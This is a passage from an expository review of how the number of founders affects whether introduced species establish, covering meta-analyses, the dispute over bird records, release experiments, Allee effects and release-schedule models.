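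A researcher studying only the first species might have concluded that propagule pressure doesn't matter, while one studying only the second might have concluded that it matters a lot. Duncan argues that studies can conflict in this way because each result depends on the range of sites and release sizes in the data. He recommends models in which the number of founders and the environment act together, rather than tests of which predicts establishment better.

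Duncan counted a release as a success if beetles were present at the last visit, on average about four years after release, and some of those populations may have died out since. He also chose the climate measure for each species from 16 candidates because it fitted the outcomes best, which makes climate look somewhat more predictive than it would be in new data. That can hardly explain a pattern as sharp as the one in *O. gazella*. Because every release of both species had at least 50 beetles, the data provide little evidence about Allee effects, which should be strongest in the smallest groups.

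### Reading a fitted curve

A fitted curve is most reliable within the range of release sizes that produced it. The National Academies note that a short stretch of a curve can look like a straight line, and that the lower end of an S-shaped curve can look as if it will keep getting steeper. Neither pattern can continue indefinitely, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Moulton and Cropper found no trend among releases of two to ten birds, but that range is too narrow to show much about the rest of the curve.

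The parameters also belong to a particular species in particular conditions. Laboratory curves, for example, usually overstate the chances in the wild, where the founders spread out and soon have fewer neighbours. (Currents or flocking can have the opposite effect by bringing them together.)

A close fit may not reveal what causes a curve's shape. In *Translating macroecological models to predict microbial establishment probability*, Klimasmith, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a soil bacterium to potted grasses at several concentrations and fitted a Weibull-type curve to its survival. The fitted probability rose only from about 56% to 65% between the weakest and strongest live doses, a 125,000-fold increase in concentration. The fitted value of c was 0.19, which makes the curve so flat that it is the opposite of what an Allee effect produces, yet they took the good fit as a sign that including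 an Allee effect had helped. This value also can't be compared with c in the zebra mussel model, because Klimasmith and colleagues took the logarithm of the concentration before fitting the curve.

No fitted curve can show that any number of founders above zero is safe. If founders are independent, even one has a chance p of establishing a population. An Allee effect makes that chance smaller, but usually not zero. It is zero only for biological reasons, such as when the species cannot live in the place or when a lone animal needs a mate and has not already mated. Observed failures do not prove that a number is safe either. If 20 releases of five animals all fail, each release could still have had as much as a 14% chance of success, since at that rate 20 failures in a row would happen about one time in 20.

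A small risk also adds up over repeated releases, so a limit on numbers has to start from an acceptable level of risk. In *Managing propagule pressure to prevent invasive species establishments*, Stringham and Lockwood (2021) developed a method for calculating the size and number of releases that a given level of risk permits. They found that the estimated probability of establishment could vary by over 50% if the size of the releases, their number or the shape of the curve was unknown. The number of individuals permitted also depends heavily on p. If founders are independent, a 1% limit on the risk from a single release would permit five beetles at the average chance for *O. alexis*, but not even one individual at 9% per founder.

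## What the pooled studies show

Results from single species can conflict, as they did for the two Australian dung beetles. Reviewers have therefore pooled many studies to find which factors consistently predict establishment across groups of organisms.

### Early reviews

In a 2005 review, Lockwood and colleagues singled out propagule pressure as a predictor of establishment. The same year, Cassey, Blackburn, Duncan and Lockwood pooled the results of regional bird studies in *Lessons from the establishment of exotic species* and found that features of the individual introduction, such as the number of birds released, predicted establishment more consistently than anything else.

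According to Bomford (2008), Hayes and Barry (2008) examined 24 studies of establishment in six groups of animals and found only three characteristics consistently associated with success: a match between the new place and the species' usual climate or habitat, a record of establishing elsewhere, and the number of individuals or releases. A record of establishing elsewhere is useful to a border official but explains little, since it may reflect either the species' traits or people's habit of releasing it in large numbers.

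Simberloff wrote in 2009 that most research still concentrated on species traits, while evidence was building that propagule pressure mattered for both establishment and spread. He counted the timing and location of arrivals as part of propagule pressure, along with the size and number of releases.

In these reviews, "consistent" mostly means that studies repeatedly found an effect in the same direction. A weak effect can be consistent in this sense, so the reviews did not establish how much the number of founders matters.

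### The 2018 meta-analysis

Cassey and colleagues measured the effect with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. Their search found about 3,000 papers, of which 769 looked relevant. They rejected all but 56, mostly because the others had inferred the number of founders from genetic data or had studied spread instead of establishment. The 56 studies appeared between 1986 and 2016 and gave 96 estimates of the effect: 61 for vertebrates, 25 for invertebrates and only ten for plants. Eight of the studies used overlapping records of birds in New Zealand. The researchers grouped studies that shared data so that they would not count the same birds repeatedly as independent evidence.

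The original studies reported their results in different units, so Cassey and colleagues converted each one into a correlation, r. This is 0 if the number of founders and the outcome are unrelated and 1 if they are perfectly related. They then applied a transformation devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

Zr = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

Correlations cannot exceed 1, so the errors in estimates near that limit are lopsided. Zr is easier to average because it has no upper limit and its margin of error depends almost entirely on the number of observations. The two measures are nearly equal when the correlation is weak.

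The mean Zr was 0.47, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true mean with 95% probability, according to the model) of 0.34 to 0.59. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.44 (0.33 to 0.53). Squaring 0.44 gives 0.19, so the number of founders accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in outcomes in an average study, which is substantial for a single variable.

Cassey and colleagues found no detectable difference in effect size between experiments, historical records and proxies, or between local and global studies. The proxies included the number of nineteenth-century catalogues that offered a plant for sale and the abundance of a bird in Taiwanese markets. They had expected experiments to show larger effects than historical records, and proxies to show smaller ones. But only 11 of the estimates came from experiments and only five from local studies, so they could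 have missed a moderate difference.

The effects of propagule pressure were weaker in analyses that included other predictors. Cassey and colleagues suggest that the number of founders partly reflects other factors, such as how many young a species produces each year. If people release more individuals of fast-breeding species, an analysis that ignores breeding rates will overestimate the effect of founder numbers.

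Effects also seemed weaker in plants, perhaps because many plants can reproduce without a mate, but ten estimates are too few to settle this. *Propagule pressure historic US plant sales explains establishment not invasion*, a later analysis of ornamental plants in the United States, found a strong relationship. A species was likely to have established if people had introduced it to as few as eight locations.

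### How much the results vary

Cassey and colleagues describe the effect of propagule pressure as remarkably consistent in size and shape. The average was positive in every subset of the data, but individual estimates varied widely. Sampling error accounted for only 3% of the variation, differences between studies for 19%, and differences between estimates within the same study for 78%.

These two sources of real variation had standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.41, which combine to 0.46. If the true effects follow a bell curve around the mean of 0.47, about one in seven should be negative. Some studies have reported negative relationships, including one of fish in California. The estimate of the mean is reliable, but it is a poor guide to what will happen with a particular species in a particular region.

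Most of this variation is unexplained. The best explanation Cassey and colleagues found was whether an analysis included other predictors, but the standard deviation within studies was still 0.41 after accounting for this.

The range of release sizes explained some of the differences among studies that counted individuals. Effects were strongest where releases differed by about 100 individuals or fewer, and weaker where they differed by thousands. This makes sense if the establishment curve has largely levelled off by 100, because 5,000 founders would then be little more likely to establish than 500. Effects also looked stronger when researchers sorted releases into a few broad size classes. Cassey and colleagues warn against this, because a researcher who picks the boundaries after seeing the data can easily exaggerate the effect.

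Journals may also prefer to publish positive results. If they do, published small studies should tend to report larger effects than big ones, because small studies with weak results are the most likely to go unpublished. Cassey and colleagues found no sign of this pattern, but the results were so scattered that their test could have missed a modest bias.

Some critics suspected that the whole effect came from New Zealand, where nineteenth-century acclimatisation societies released foreign birds and kept unusually good records. The mean Zr for those birds was 0.74, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.99. Cassey and colleagues see no evidence that the effect is notably larger there, because this interval overlaps the one for all studies. That reading is generous, since the overall mean of 0.47 is just below the New Zealand interval. Still, only eight of the 56 studies covered these birds, and the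 effect appears in many other places and organisms.

### The effect in experiments

A correlation measures how closely outcomes follow the number of founders, but it does not give the chance that a release of a given size will establish. To estimate that chance, Cassey and colleagues used 11 experiments with usable raw data. Each experiment started populations with different numbers of founders and recorded which populations survived after a set time, always longer than one generation.

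Each tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of survival by 11.1, with a 95% interval of 7.0 to 18.5. If a group of founders has a 30% chance of survival (odds of 0.43), a group ten times as large would have odds of 4.8, or an 83% chance. At the two ends of the interval, that chance would be 75% or 89%. Doubling the number of founders roughly doubles the odds, which would raise a 30% chance to 47%.

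The number of founders affected survival most between 10 and 100. Groups of about 10 usually failed, and groups of about 100 usually survived. Cassey and colleagues conclude that authorities should preferably prevent accidental releases altogether, or otherwise try to keep each one below ten individuals. The range is an average, however, and in some experiments groups of fewer than ten had a better than 80% chance of surviving. Surviving for a little more than one generation is also easier than establishing permanently.

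Conservation projects show a similar pattern. Mongabay's *Wildlife releases have a mixed record and climate change complicates things* (2021) describes a review by a researcher, Morris, which found that projects did better when they released between 20 and 50 animals. One team failed to establish fodies, which are small songbirds, on an island with three birds but succeeded with 21. The team had reviewed the whole project between the two attempts, so the larger number of birds may not fully explain the success.

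### The dispute over bird records

The main critics of this literature are Michael Moulton, Wendell Cropper and their co-authors, who have argued with Blackburn's group about bird introductions for more than a decade. In 2011 they disputed the evidence from New Zealand. Blackburn, Prowse and colleagues (2011) re-analysed it and concluded that propagule pressure was a primary determinant of establishment. Moulton, Cropper and Avery (2012) replied in *Historical records of passerine introductions to New Zealand* that the records were too flawed to support that conclusion.

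Moulton and Cropper broadened the challenge in 2019 with the database of 832 introductions from around the world. They reasoned that the number of birds released should matter most in the smallest groups, but they found no trend among releases of two to ten birds. These releases also succeeded almost as often as releases of 11 to 100, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their table also includes larger releases, and combining its rows shows a clearer trend.

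| Birds released | Introductions | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | 227 | 64 | 28% |
| 11–100 | 308 | 105 | 34% |
| More than 100 | 297 | 142 | 48% |

Moulton and Cropper sorted the 832 introductions into 38 size classes and again found no significant relationship. Blackburn, Cassey, Lockwood and Duncan replied in 2020 in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*. The classes ranged from four introductions to 227, so a sound analysis has to give the larger classes more weight. When Blackburn's group weighted the same 38 classes this way, the relationship was highly significant. They also found an error in the original graph, which showed the success rate for the class of 227 as between below zero and almost 100%, when the correct range was 23% to 34%.

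Moulton and Cropper had themselves found a significant positive relationship between propagule pressure and establishment when they analysed the introductions individually. They set it aside because the data mixed so many species, places and periods. But such variation is a reason to account for species and place in the analysis. When Blackburn's group did so, the slope rose from 0.33 to 0.96.

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a slope gives the number by which the odds are multiplied. The table shows this calculation for a release with a 30% chance of success.

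| Source of the slope | Slope | Multiple of the odds for ten times the founders | New chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, numbers alone | 0.33 | 1.4 | 37% |
| Birds, allowing for kind and location | 0.96 | 2.6 | 53% |
| Experiments | 2.41 | 11.1 | 83% |

At the slope of 0.96, raising the odds elevenfold would take more than 300 times as many birds. The slopes for birds and experiments clearly differ. For a tenfold increase in founders, the 95% interval for the birds runs from about 2.1 to 3.2 times the odds, well below the 7.0 to 18.5 in the experiments. Experimenters know exactly how many founders they used and can keep conditions similar, whereas the bird records combine many climates and uncertain counts. Citing the 2018 meta-analysis, Blackburn's group call the effects in experiments and historical records statistically indistinguishable, which is true of the correlations but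 not the slopes.

The gap between the two slopes also helps to interpret the flat result for very small releases. At the experimental slope, going from two birds to ten would multiply the odds of establishment by more than five, and a rise that steep would probably have shown up in 227 introductions. At the slope of 0.96, the odds would only double, which is much easier to miss. Success rates also varied by chance between neighbouring release sizes, from 11 out of 30 for eight birds to one out of 11 for nine. When Blackburn's group widened the range to between two and 49 birds, the odds rose about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in release size.

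### Later releases and poor records

Moulton and Cropper have a stronger objection, which is that the totals can include birds released after a species has already established. Suppose people release 20 birds of each of two species. One dies out and nobody tries again. The other establishes, and hunters add 480 more birds over the next decade. The database would then list a failure with 20 birds and a success with 500, even though both populations started with 20. Enough cases like this could create a relationship between the number of birds released and success where none existed.

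Blackburn's group reply that, in an earlier analysis of historical records, success did not consistently lead to further releases. The number of founders also predicted establishment among birds that people had released only once, which later additions cannot explain. The relationship remains after excluding game birds, whose populations hunters and wildlife managers most often supplemented. Among the other birds, a tenfold increase in founders was associated with 3.4 times the odds of establishment. These checks make it unlikely that later releases explain the whole effect, but they do not establish how much later releases inflate the totals for particular species.

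Nobody disputes that the records contain mistakes. Pipek (2015) checked a list of New Zealand releases that Moulton and others had compiled for the Otago Acclimatisation Society's region, and found that 773 of the listed birds had gone to other parts of the country or abroad. Pipek also agreed with Moulton's side that earlier researchers had handled the records inconsistently.

Random errors in the recorded number of founders usually weaken the apparent relationship between founder number and establishment, because they mix some small releases in with the large ones and some large releases in with the small ones. Poor records may therefore be one reason the slopes for birds are so much shallower than those from experiments. To create a false relationship, the errors would have to depend on the outcome, as they do when a total includes birds released after a population had established.

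### Whether numbers are the strongest predictor

Moulton and Cropper mainly object to the claim that propagule pressure matters more than anything else. The 2018 meta-analysis cannot show whether that claim is true, because it pooled only the effects of propagule pressure. To rank propagule pressure against climate and species traits, it would need to pool their effects in the same way.

The 2020 re-analysis of the birds offers a more direct comparison. Its measure of explained variation, called a pseudo-R², was 0.125 for the number of founders and 0.480 for the whole model. The kind of bird and the location together account for the difference of 0.355, almost three times as much as the number of founders. The remaining 0.52 covers chance and anything else the model left out.

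The same figures can be converted to odds. The usual method gives the unexplained part a fixed variance of π²/3, or 3.29, on the log-odds scale. If this is 52% of the total variance, the number of founders accounts for 0.79, and kind and location account for 2.25. The square roots of these variances are standard deviations, which represent a typical difference between introductions. A typical difference in the number of founders, about eightfold, multiplied the odds of success by 2.4, while a typical difference in kind and location multiplied them by 4.5.

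Even so, propagule pressure could be the strongest single predictor. "Location" includes climate, food, predators, competitors and much else, and each of these might explain less than the number of founders if analyzed separately. Blackburn's group report that in their global analysis of birds, features of the location together explained the most variation, but the number of founders explained more than any other single variable. The ranking therefore depends partly on how finely researchers divide the other predictors.

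How much of the variation in establishment the number of founders explains also depends on how much the releases differ in size. The bird introductions range from a pair to several million. If every importer had released 50 birds, the number of founders would have explained none of the variation, even though adding birds to any one release would have improved its chance of establishment just as much.

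In some places, releasing more founders makes no difference, which matters to anyone planning or trying to prevent a release. Moulton and Cropper report that common pheasants failed in nine southeastern American states however many birds were released, and that chukar partridges never established in the eastern states despite very large releases. Of 17 game bird species released in the continental United States, 13 failed every time, but ten of those 13 succeeded elsewhere.

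## Experiments that vary the number of founders

The people who imported pheasants and starlings chose how many birds to release, and they may have released more where they expected success. In an experiment, the researcher sets the number released at each site, ideally at random, so any other differences between sites that receive 500 insects and sites that receive 20 should be due to chance. The researcher also adds no animals to populations that are doing well, and records every failure.

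Researchers can't responsibly release a harmful species somewhere new just to see whether it survives, so they mostly work with insects already approved for biological control or species that already live in the area, or run the experiments in closed containers. Nearly all of these organisms can live where the researchers put them, so the experiments leave out many of the hopeless releases common in historical records.

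### Insects released in the field

Grevstad (1999, *Experimental Invasions Using Biological Control Introductions*) released two species of leaf beetle at 36 sites in central New York State to control purple loosestrife, a European plant that has invaded North American wetlands. The releases contained 20, 60, 180 or 540 beetles, and Grevstad counted the survivors over the next three years. In both species, larger groups were more likely to establish. Larger groups also had higher growth rates per beetle, which suggests an Allee effect, since chance births and deaths should not change the average number of young per beetle.

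Grevstad also released 20 egg-carrying females singly, and one of them, a *Galerucella calmariensis*, founded a population that lasted for the three generations of the study. The species is also in Zayed and colleagues' list of successes from single females, but Grevstad recorded the 19 failures as well. One success in 20 releases suggests a rate of about 5% per female, though with so few releases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

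Memmott and colleagues included even smaller groups in a New Zealand trial, where they released the sap-sucking broom psyllid in groups of 2, 4, 10, 30, 90 or 270. Williams, Brockerhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Probing the role of propagule pressure, stochasticity, and Allee effects*, report that larger releases established more often but that the trial gave no evidence of an Allee effect. About 30% of the release sites lost their insects within five years because the sites were destroyed, which extra founders could not have prevented.

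Williams and colleagues ran their own trial in New Zealand with *Neolema ogloblini*, a leaf beetle that eats the weed *Tradescantia*. At each of 30 sites, they set out a square metre of potted host plants and released 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 beetles, with five sites for each number. After 19 weeks, all ten populations founded by 32 or 64 beetles had survived, compared with nine of the 20 founded by 16 or fewer. With only ten larger releases, their true failure rate could still be as high as about a quarter. At four sites the beetles disappeared within a week, perhaps because they flew away or predators ate them. Any that flew away were unlikely to find the plant elsewhere, since in a separate test with 1,200 beetles, only 1% found an empty patch of it 60 metres away.

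In the trial, a population counted as established if any of its offspring reached the pupal stage. This is a lenient criterion, because populations were growing slowly or shrinking at all release sizes. The trial also ended before winter, in a district with 10 to 50 days of frost a year. Williams and colleagues thought 40 beetles might be enough to establish a population but recommended releasing at least 100 for weed control, partly because of losses over winter.

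Williams and colleagues also found signs of an Allee effect. Growth per beetle rose with release size at first and then levelled off or fell, perhaps because the larger groups ran short of food. But the curve explained only 17% of the variation and fitted only slightly better than a straight line. Because zero has no logarithm, the team also added a very small number to each growth rate before taking logs, which gave extinct populations extremely low values. All of these populations came from small releases, so chance extinctions could have pulled down the small-release end of the curve without any Allee effect. The team cautiously concluded that both chance and an Allee effect were at work.

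In *The role of propagule pressure in experimental bark beetle invasions*, Chase, Kelly and colleagues (2023) released two species of bark beetle near cut logs that stood in for trees, sometimes in the open and sometimes in cages that kept the beetles from flying away. Larger groups of both species were more likely to colonize the logs, but *Hylurgus ligniperda* succeeded with fewer beetles than *Ips pini*. *H. ligniperda* is a successful invader in many parts of the world and *I. pini* is not, and Chase and colleagues suggest that the number of beetles each species needs to colonize may explain why. This is plausible, but they tested *H. ligniperda* in New Zealand and *I. pini* in North America, so the difference in the numbers needed could partly reflect differences between the two places.

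Surprisingly, Chase and colleagues detected an Allee effect only in *H. ligniperda*, the better invader. Its critical group size was smaller when they released the beetles one metre from the logs rather than ten. They propose that regulators use such thresholds as limits when setting rules for treating traded wood. The effect of distance makes this difficult, because nobody knows how far from a suitable tree a beetle carried in traded wood will emerge. Colonizing a log is also only the first step towards a lasting population.

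### Water fleas in a lake

The spiny water flea, a small crustacean that invaded the Great Lakes, reproduces asexually in summer, then mates in autumn and produces eggs that survive the winter. A single founder can therefore start a population in summer, but her descendants need mates in autumn for the population to return in spring.

Gertzen, Leung and Yan (2011), in *Propagule pressure, Allee effects and the probability of establishment*, followed this whole cycle in 19 plastic enclosures in an Ontario lake, each a tube one metre wide and nine metres deep. In August they added between one and 32 animals to each enclosure. Ten of the enclosures received only one or two, because chance matters most in the smallest groups. In October they collected the eggs, kept them cold and dark in the laboratory for four months, and then warmed them slightly. They counted a population as established if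 at least one egg hatched. Eight of the 19 populations established, and those with more founders were much more likely to do so.

During the asexual phase, growth per animal was no faster in larger groups. In the sexual phase, animals in enclosures with more animals left more eggs each, which suggests that those in emptier enclosures had trouble finding mates. This correlation depended on excluding one enclosure, where only three animals had lived but four eggs were found. Including it reduced the correlation from 0.51 to 0.15, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small experiment. However, a model that included a shortage of mates fitted the egg counts far better than one that did not, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

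Gertzen and colleagues combined the experiment with field data to simulate releases on different dates. The percentages below come from the curves they fitted to those simulations.

| Founders | Released by mid-August | Released in mid-September |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 48% | 29% |
| 10 | 66% | 55% |
| 20 | 76% | 73% |

A late release leaves little time for asexual reproduction before mating begins. This greatly reduces a lone founder's chance of establishing a population but makes little difference to a group of 20. The Allee effect is therefore weak early in the season and stronger later, even for the same species in the same lake.

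In an earlier model, based on well-established populations, two founders had a 90% chance of success. The new estimate of about 25% is much lower, even though conditions in the enclosures favoured establishment. Netting kept out predatory midge larvae, and the researchers topped up the water fleas' prey every two weeks. Each enclosure also held only about seven cubic metres of water, so even a single animal put the density at more than 100 times the minimum for establishment in another model.

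The results also raise doubt about the formula 1 − q^N, which assumes that founders succeed or fail independently. Conditions were similar throughout the experiment, but egg production varied among enclosures as if the animals within each one tended to do well or badly together. Gertzen and colleagues suspect this happened because each population consisted largely of close relatives with the same traits. They formed this explanation after seeing the data, and it is based on only a few enclosures.

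### Seeds and the plants already there

Von Holle and Simberloff (2005), in *Ecological resistance to biological invasion overwhelmed by propagule pressure*, tested whether a large supply of seed can overcome competition from existing vegetation on the forest floor. In a single field experiment, they varied the number of propagules, the number of resident species and the physical conditions. The number of propagules and the density of resident plants influenced invasion most. Flooding and the number of resident species made very little difference.

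The title therefore fits resistance from a diverse plant community better than resistance from a dense one. Density also varied naturally among the plots, so another feature of the densely covered plots, such as deeper shade, could have contributed to the apparent effect of density.

Other plant studies have produced different results, and Byun (2014) describes research on how seed supply interacts with other influences on invasion as inconsistent. The elevenfold rise in odds from the pooled experiments does not resolve this inconsistency, because Cassey and colleagues estimated it from nine sets of results for invertebrates, five for vertebrates and none for plants.

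*Synergistic Effects of Microenvironmental Heterogeneity and Propagule Pressure Drive the Adaptive Expansion*, a 2025 study of an invasive wetland plant in a dry region, found that sowing density was the strongest predictor of establishment. Dense sowing partly made up for dry soil on the middle and upper parts of slopes, possibly because more seeds made it likelier that some would land in a damp spot. The year in which the seed was collected made no clear difference to initial establishment, but plants from seed collected in 2010 survived less well in the long term.

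### Separating numbers, genes and habitat

A larger group usually brings more genetic variation, so an ordinary release experiment can't show whether the variation or the number of individuals helps. Hufbauer, Rutschmann and colleagues (2013), in *Role of propagule pressure in colonization success*, separated the effects of number and variation in three experiments with whiteflies, small sap-sucking insects. They independently varied the number of founders and whether the founders were inbred or outbred. They released the insects either on the kind of plant they came from or on an unfamiliar, more difficult one.

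Populations with more founders produced more adults, as did those with outbred founders. But twice as many parents should produce about twice as many young even if larger groups have no other advantage. When Hufbauer and colleagues looked at the net reproductive rate, which accounts for the number of parents, only genetic background had a consistent effect. Inbreeding also reduced establishment more in the harsher habitat. These effects appeared quickly, unlike the delayed extinctions in the parasitoid wasp experiment described earlier.

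Habitat can also determine whether the number of founders matters, as it did for one of the Australian dung beetles. *Propagule pressure helps overcome adverse environmental conditions during population establishment* reports an experiment with laboratory-reared fruit flies in which temperature had a greater effect on establishment than either the number of founders or the number of introductions. Larger founding populations were more likely to establish at unfavourable temperatures, but founder numbers made almost no difference at the best temperatures.

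### Why some laboratory experiments find little effect

Several laboratory experiments have found only weak effects of founder numbers. *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*, the parasitoid wasp study, suggests some reasons. Animals in small containers can easily find mates and usually have plenty of food and no predators. Their populations may grow so fast that chance variation in births and deaths threatens them for only a generation or so. A weak effect under these conditions is poor evidence that founder numbers don't matter in the wild, where growth is often slower and the dangerous period longer.

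The wasp experiment had 108 populations, each founded by 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 mated females. Each population had either two or ten patches of moth eggs for the wasps' young to feed on. Founder numbers affected extinction only in populations with two patches, where those founded by five or fewer females were more likely to go extinct.

Extinction rates also differed with the wasps' origin. By the fifth generation, about 5% of populations from Réunion had died out, compared with 40% to 60% of those from Taiwan and Vietnam. In a separate test, the researchers paired females with either a brother or a random male from the same strain and found no difference in how well the resulting populations did. This makes ordinary inbreeding depression an unlikely explanation for the extinctions, though a gradual loss of genetic variation could still have contributed.

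Most of the extinctions came late, in populations that had already grown as large as their food supply allowed. If the researchers had stopped when the first offspring matured, which is enough for establishment under Williams and colleagues' definition, they would have counted most of these populations as successes.

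## Few large releases or many small ones

Someone with 50 beetles to release can put them all out together or in five groups of ten. If each founder fails independently with probability q, the choice doesn't affect the chance that at least one group establishes. A single group of 50 dies out with probability q^50. A group of ten dies out with probability q^10, so all five die out with probability (q^10)^5, which is also q^50. At the 9% chance of success per founder used earlier, both plans succeed 99% of the time.

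The choice matters when the founders in a group share the same risks or depend on each other. Shared risks favour many small releases, while dependence usually favours a few large ones.

### Disasters and thresholds

Suppose each release has a 50% chance of a disaster, such as a storm or a late frost, that kills all its founders. Otherwise each founder has its usual 9% chance of success. One release of 50 then succeeds about 50% of the time, because it is almost certain to establish if it avoids disaster. A release of ten succeeds only 31% of the time, but the chance that at least one of five such releases succeeds is 84%. Splitting the founders further, into fifty releases of a single beetle, would raise the chance of at least one success only to 90%, so most of the benefit comes from the first few splits.

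The calculation assumes that disasters strike each release separately. If all five groups go into the same valley on the same day, one storm can kill them all, and the chance falls back to 50%. Releasing groups at one site over several years also protects them less than releasing them at several sites, because the founders from the first year still have to survive the frosts of later years.

This may be one reason simulations disagree. Koontz and colleagues describe a model by Grevstad in which releases were spread over different sites, often with catastrophic losses, and many small releases did best when conditions varied. Cassey, Prowse and Blackburn modelled bird introductions with releases spread over time, and found that a single large release always did best, even in extremely variable conditions. Cassey's team instead attributed the disagreement to their simulated birds multiplying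 more slowly than Grevstad's insects.

An Allee effect can reverse the result in the beetle example. Suppose groups of fewer than 20 tend to shrink and larger groups tend to grow. A single release of 50 starts well above that threshold, while five groups of ten at separate sites all start below it and will probably die out.

Disasters and thresholds can also occur together. Suppose that each release has an independent 50% chance of being wiped out by a disaster, and that a group which escapes disaster establishes only if it is above a threshold size, somewhere between 10 and 25 individuals. One release of 50 then succeeds 50% of the time, two releases of 25 produce at least one established population 75% of the time, and five releases of ten always fail. The best plan in this example is to make as many releases as possible while keeping each one above the threshold.

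### Rescue by later arrivals

Small groups released at the same site can add up, provided the earlier founders are still alive when the next ones arrive. Ecologists call this the rescue effect. Suppose a population below the threshold of 20 halves every month. If ten animals are released each month, the population is 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 after the first four releases, and it never reaches 20. If ten are released each fortnight, it passes the threshold at the third release, going from 10 to 17 to 22. The 2019 experiment *Timing Between Successive Introduction Events Determines Establishment Success in Bacteria* found that the interval between introductions determined whether bacteria with an Allee effect established.

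If releases are so far apart that each group disappears before the next one arrives, a single release has to exceed the threshold on its own. Accidental releases vary in size, so sooner or later one will be large enough. Suppose their sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which small releases are common and large ones rare. If the threshold is a and the average release size is m, a given release exceeds the threshold with probability e^(−a/m), and the average wait is e^(a/m) times the interval between releases. The table shows the average wait for a threshold of 20 when 20 animals arrive per year on average.

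| Average release | Releases per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 1 | 2.7 years |
| 10 | 2 | 3.7 years |
| 5 | 4 | 13.6 years |
| 2 | 10 | about 2,200 years |

The wait is shortest when the average release equals the threshold. Larger releases come too rarely, and smaller ones hardly ever exceed the threshold. Drury, Drake and colleagues (2007), in *Immigration events dispersed in space and time*, used a fuller model and reached the same general result, finding that the wait grows in proportion to the interval between releases but exponentially as releases get smaller.

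Drury and colleagues then added space. In their second model, animals drift away from the place where they land, so a population can exceed the threshold at one spot and then thin out until it falls below it again. To succeed, it has to be near the habitat's carrying capacity (the density the habitat can support) across a circle with a radius of at least

R = √(D/2r) × 1/(½ − a)

where D measures how fast the animals spread out, r is their growth rate, and a is the Allee threshold as a fraction of carrying capacity. Animals that spread four times as fast need a circle twice as wide. Raising the threshold from 1% to 25% of carrying capacity also roughly doubles the radius.

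Later arrivals can therefore rescue a population only if they land near it and soon after it. In one set of simulations, populations fed by releases at a single point rose above the threshold three or four times on average before they invaded, compared with 57 times when the releases were scattered, but the total time to invasion was almost the same. In another set, with smaller and less frequent releases, invasion took about 1.6 times as long with the widest scattering as with the narrowest.

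Invasions also happened sooner near the edge of the habitat, and sooner still in a corner, because animals that would have drifted away turned back towards the release point. Drury and colleagues therefore advise ships to discharge ballast water as far as possible from harbours and from other discharges. They acknowledge that this advice depends on an Allee effect. Without one, a few animals could found a population anywhere, and scattering them might only enlarge the invaded area.

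Wittmann, Metzler and colleagues (2014), in *Decomposing propagule pressure*, compared release schedules that delivered the same average number of individuals per unit of time and measured how quickly the invasion succeeded. Frequent small releases were faster if the population tended to grow at every size, while rarer large releases were faster if it tended to shrink at some or all sizes.

A few large releases make population size fluctuate more than many small ones do. Wittmann's dissertation, *Stochastic models for the ecology and population genetics of introduced species*, explains that this variability helps a population through stages in which its average growth is negative, but hinders it when its average growth is positive. A population that tends to shrink needs an unusual upward jump to get through these stages, while one that tends to grow does not, and long gaps between releases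 only delay its start.

### Twenty beetles on four schedules

Koontz and colleagues compared few large releases with many small ones using red flour beetles. They founded 842 populations in small plastic boxes, each with 20 beetles in total. Some boxes received all 20 at once. Others received ten in each of two generations, five in each of four, or four in each of five. The food was almost entirely corn flour, on which the team expected populations to grow by about 20% per generation. On the beetles' usual wheat flour, populations more than tripled per generation. In about half the boxes, food quality varied randomly from one generation to the next.

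At generation seven, about 98% of the populations that had received five releases of four individuals were alive, compared with about 80% of those that had received one release of 20. Varying the food had no detectable effect on survival at that point.

Some of this gap comes from when the populations were measured. By generation seven, the populations from a single release had gone seven generations without new arrivals, while those from five releases had gone only three. If a population without new arrivals has a 3% risk of extinction per generation, it has a 91% chance of surviving three generations but only an 81% chance of surviving seven.

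Koontz and colleagues therefore also compared the populations three generations after their last release, which was generation three for single releases and generation seven for sets of five. Five releases of four still had the highest estimated survival, at 99%, but the difference from one release of 20 was no longer statistically significant. In their computer simulations, many small releases did better at generation seven, but fewer large ones did better three generations after the last release.

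Comparing populations on a fixed date suits a conservation programme that needs a living population by a deadline. Comparing them at the same time after their last release is more relevant to establishment, which means surviving without further releases, but it gives populations with more releases longer to grow and adapt.

Later releases also rescued some failed introductions in the experiment. Of the 602 populations that received more than one release, 104 died out and started again when the next beetles arrived. Twelve did so at least twice, including one that did so three times. A restarted population had lost its earlier founders, so it depended on fewer than 20 beetles. About 82% of the restarted populations were alive at generation seven, compared with 92% of those that were never restarted.

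Survival did not rise steadily with the number of releases. Two releases of 10 did no better than one of 20 at generation seven, and they had the lowest survival in the later comparison, at 92%. Koontz and colleagues suggest that crowding was the cause, or that so many newcomers interbred with the residents that they slowed adaptation to the corn flour. The experiment did not test either explanation.

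Several features of the experiment favoured small releases. All the females had already mated when they arrived, which removed one of the main difficulties for a group of four, finding a mate. The boxes were also small. The team's model predicted that a population would settle at about 14 beetles, so a release of 20 was overcrowded from the start, and crowded flour beetles eat each other's eggs. The populations grew well beyond that prediction, but the result might still be different in a field with room for thousands.

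Another problem was that eggs sometimes strayed between boxes on the same schedule after generation three. Of 49 populations that had fallen to one beetle with no more releases due, 12 unexpectedly survived. Koontz and colleagues counted these 12 as extinct, but they could not identify other populations that stray eggs may have helped.

### Mysids, copepods, water fleas and oysters

Sinclair and Shelley Arnott ran an experiment whose results favoured large releases, reported in Sinclair's *The Relative Importance of Population Size, Colonist Quality, and Colonist Arrival Frequency* (2018). They used *Hemimysis anomala*, a shrimp-like mysid that swarms, reproduces sexually and has invaded the Great Lakes. They added 2 to 24 mysids to each of 108 outdoor tanks, either all at once or in two or four weekly batches. They timed their counts so that the animals on each schedule had spent about the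 same average time in the tanks.

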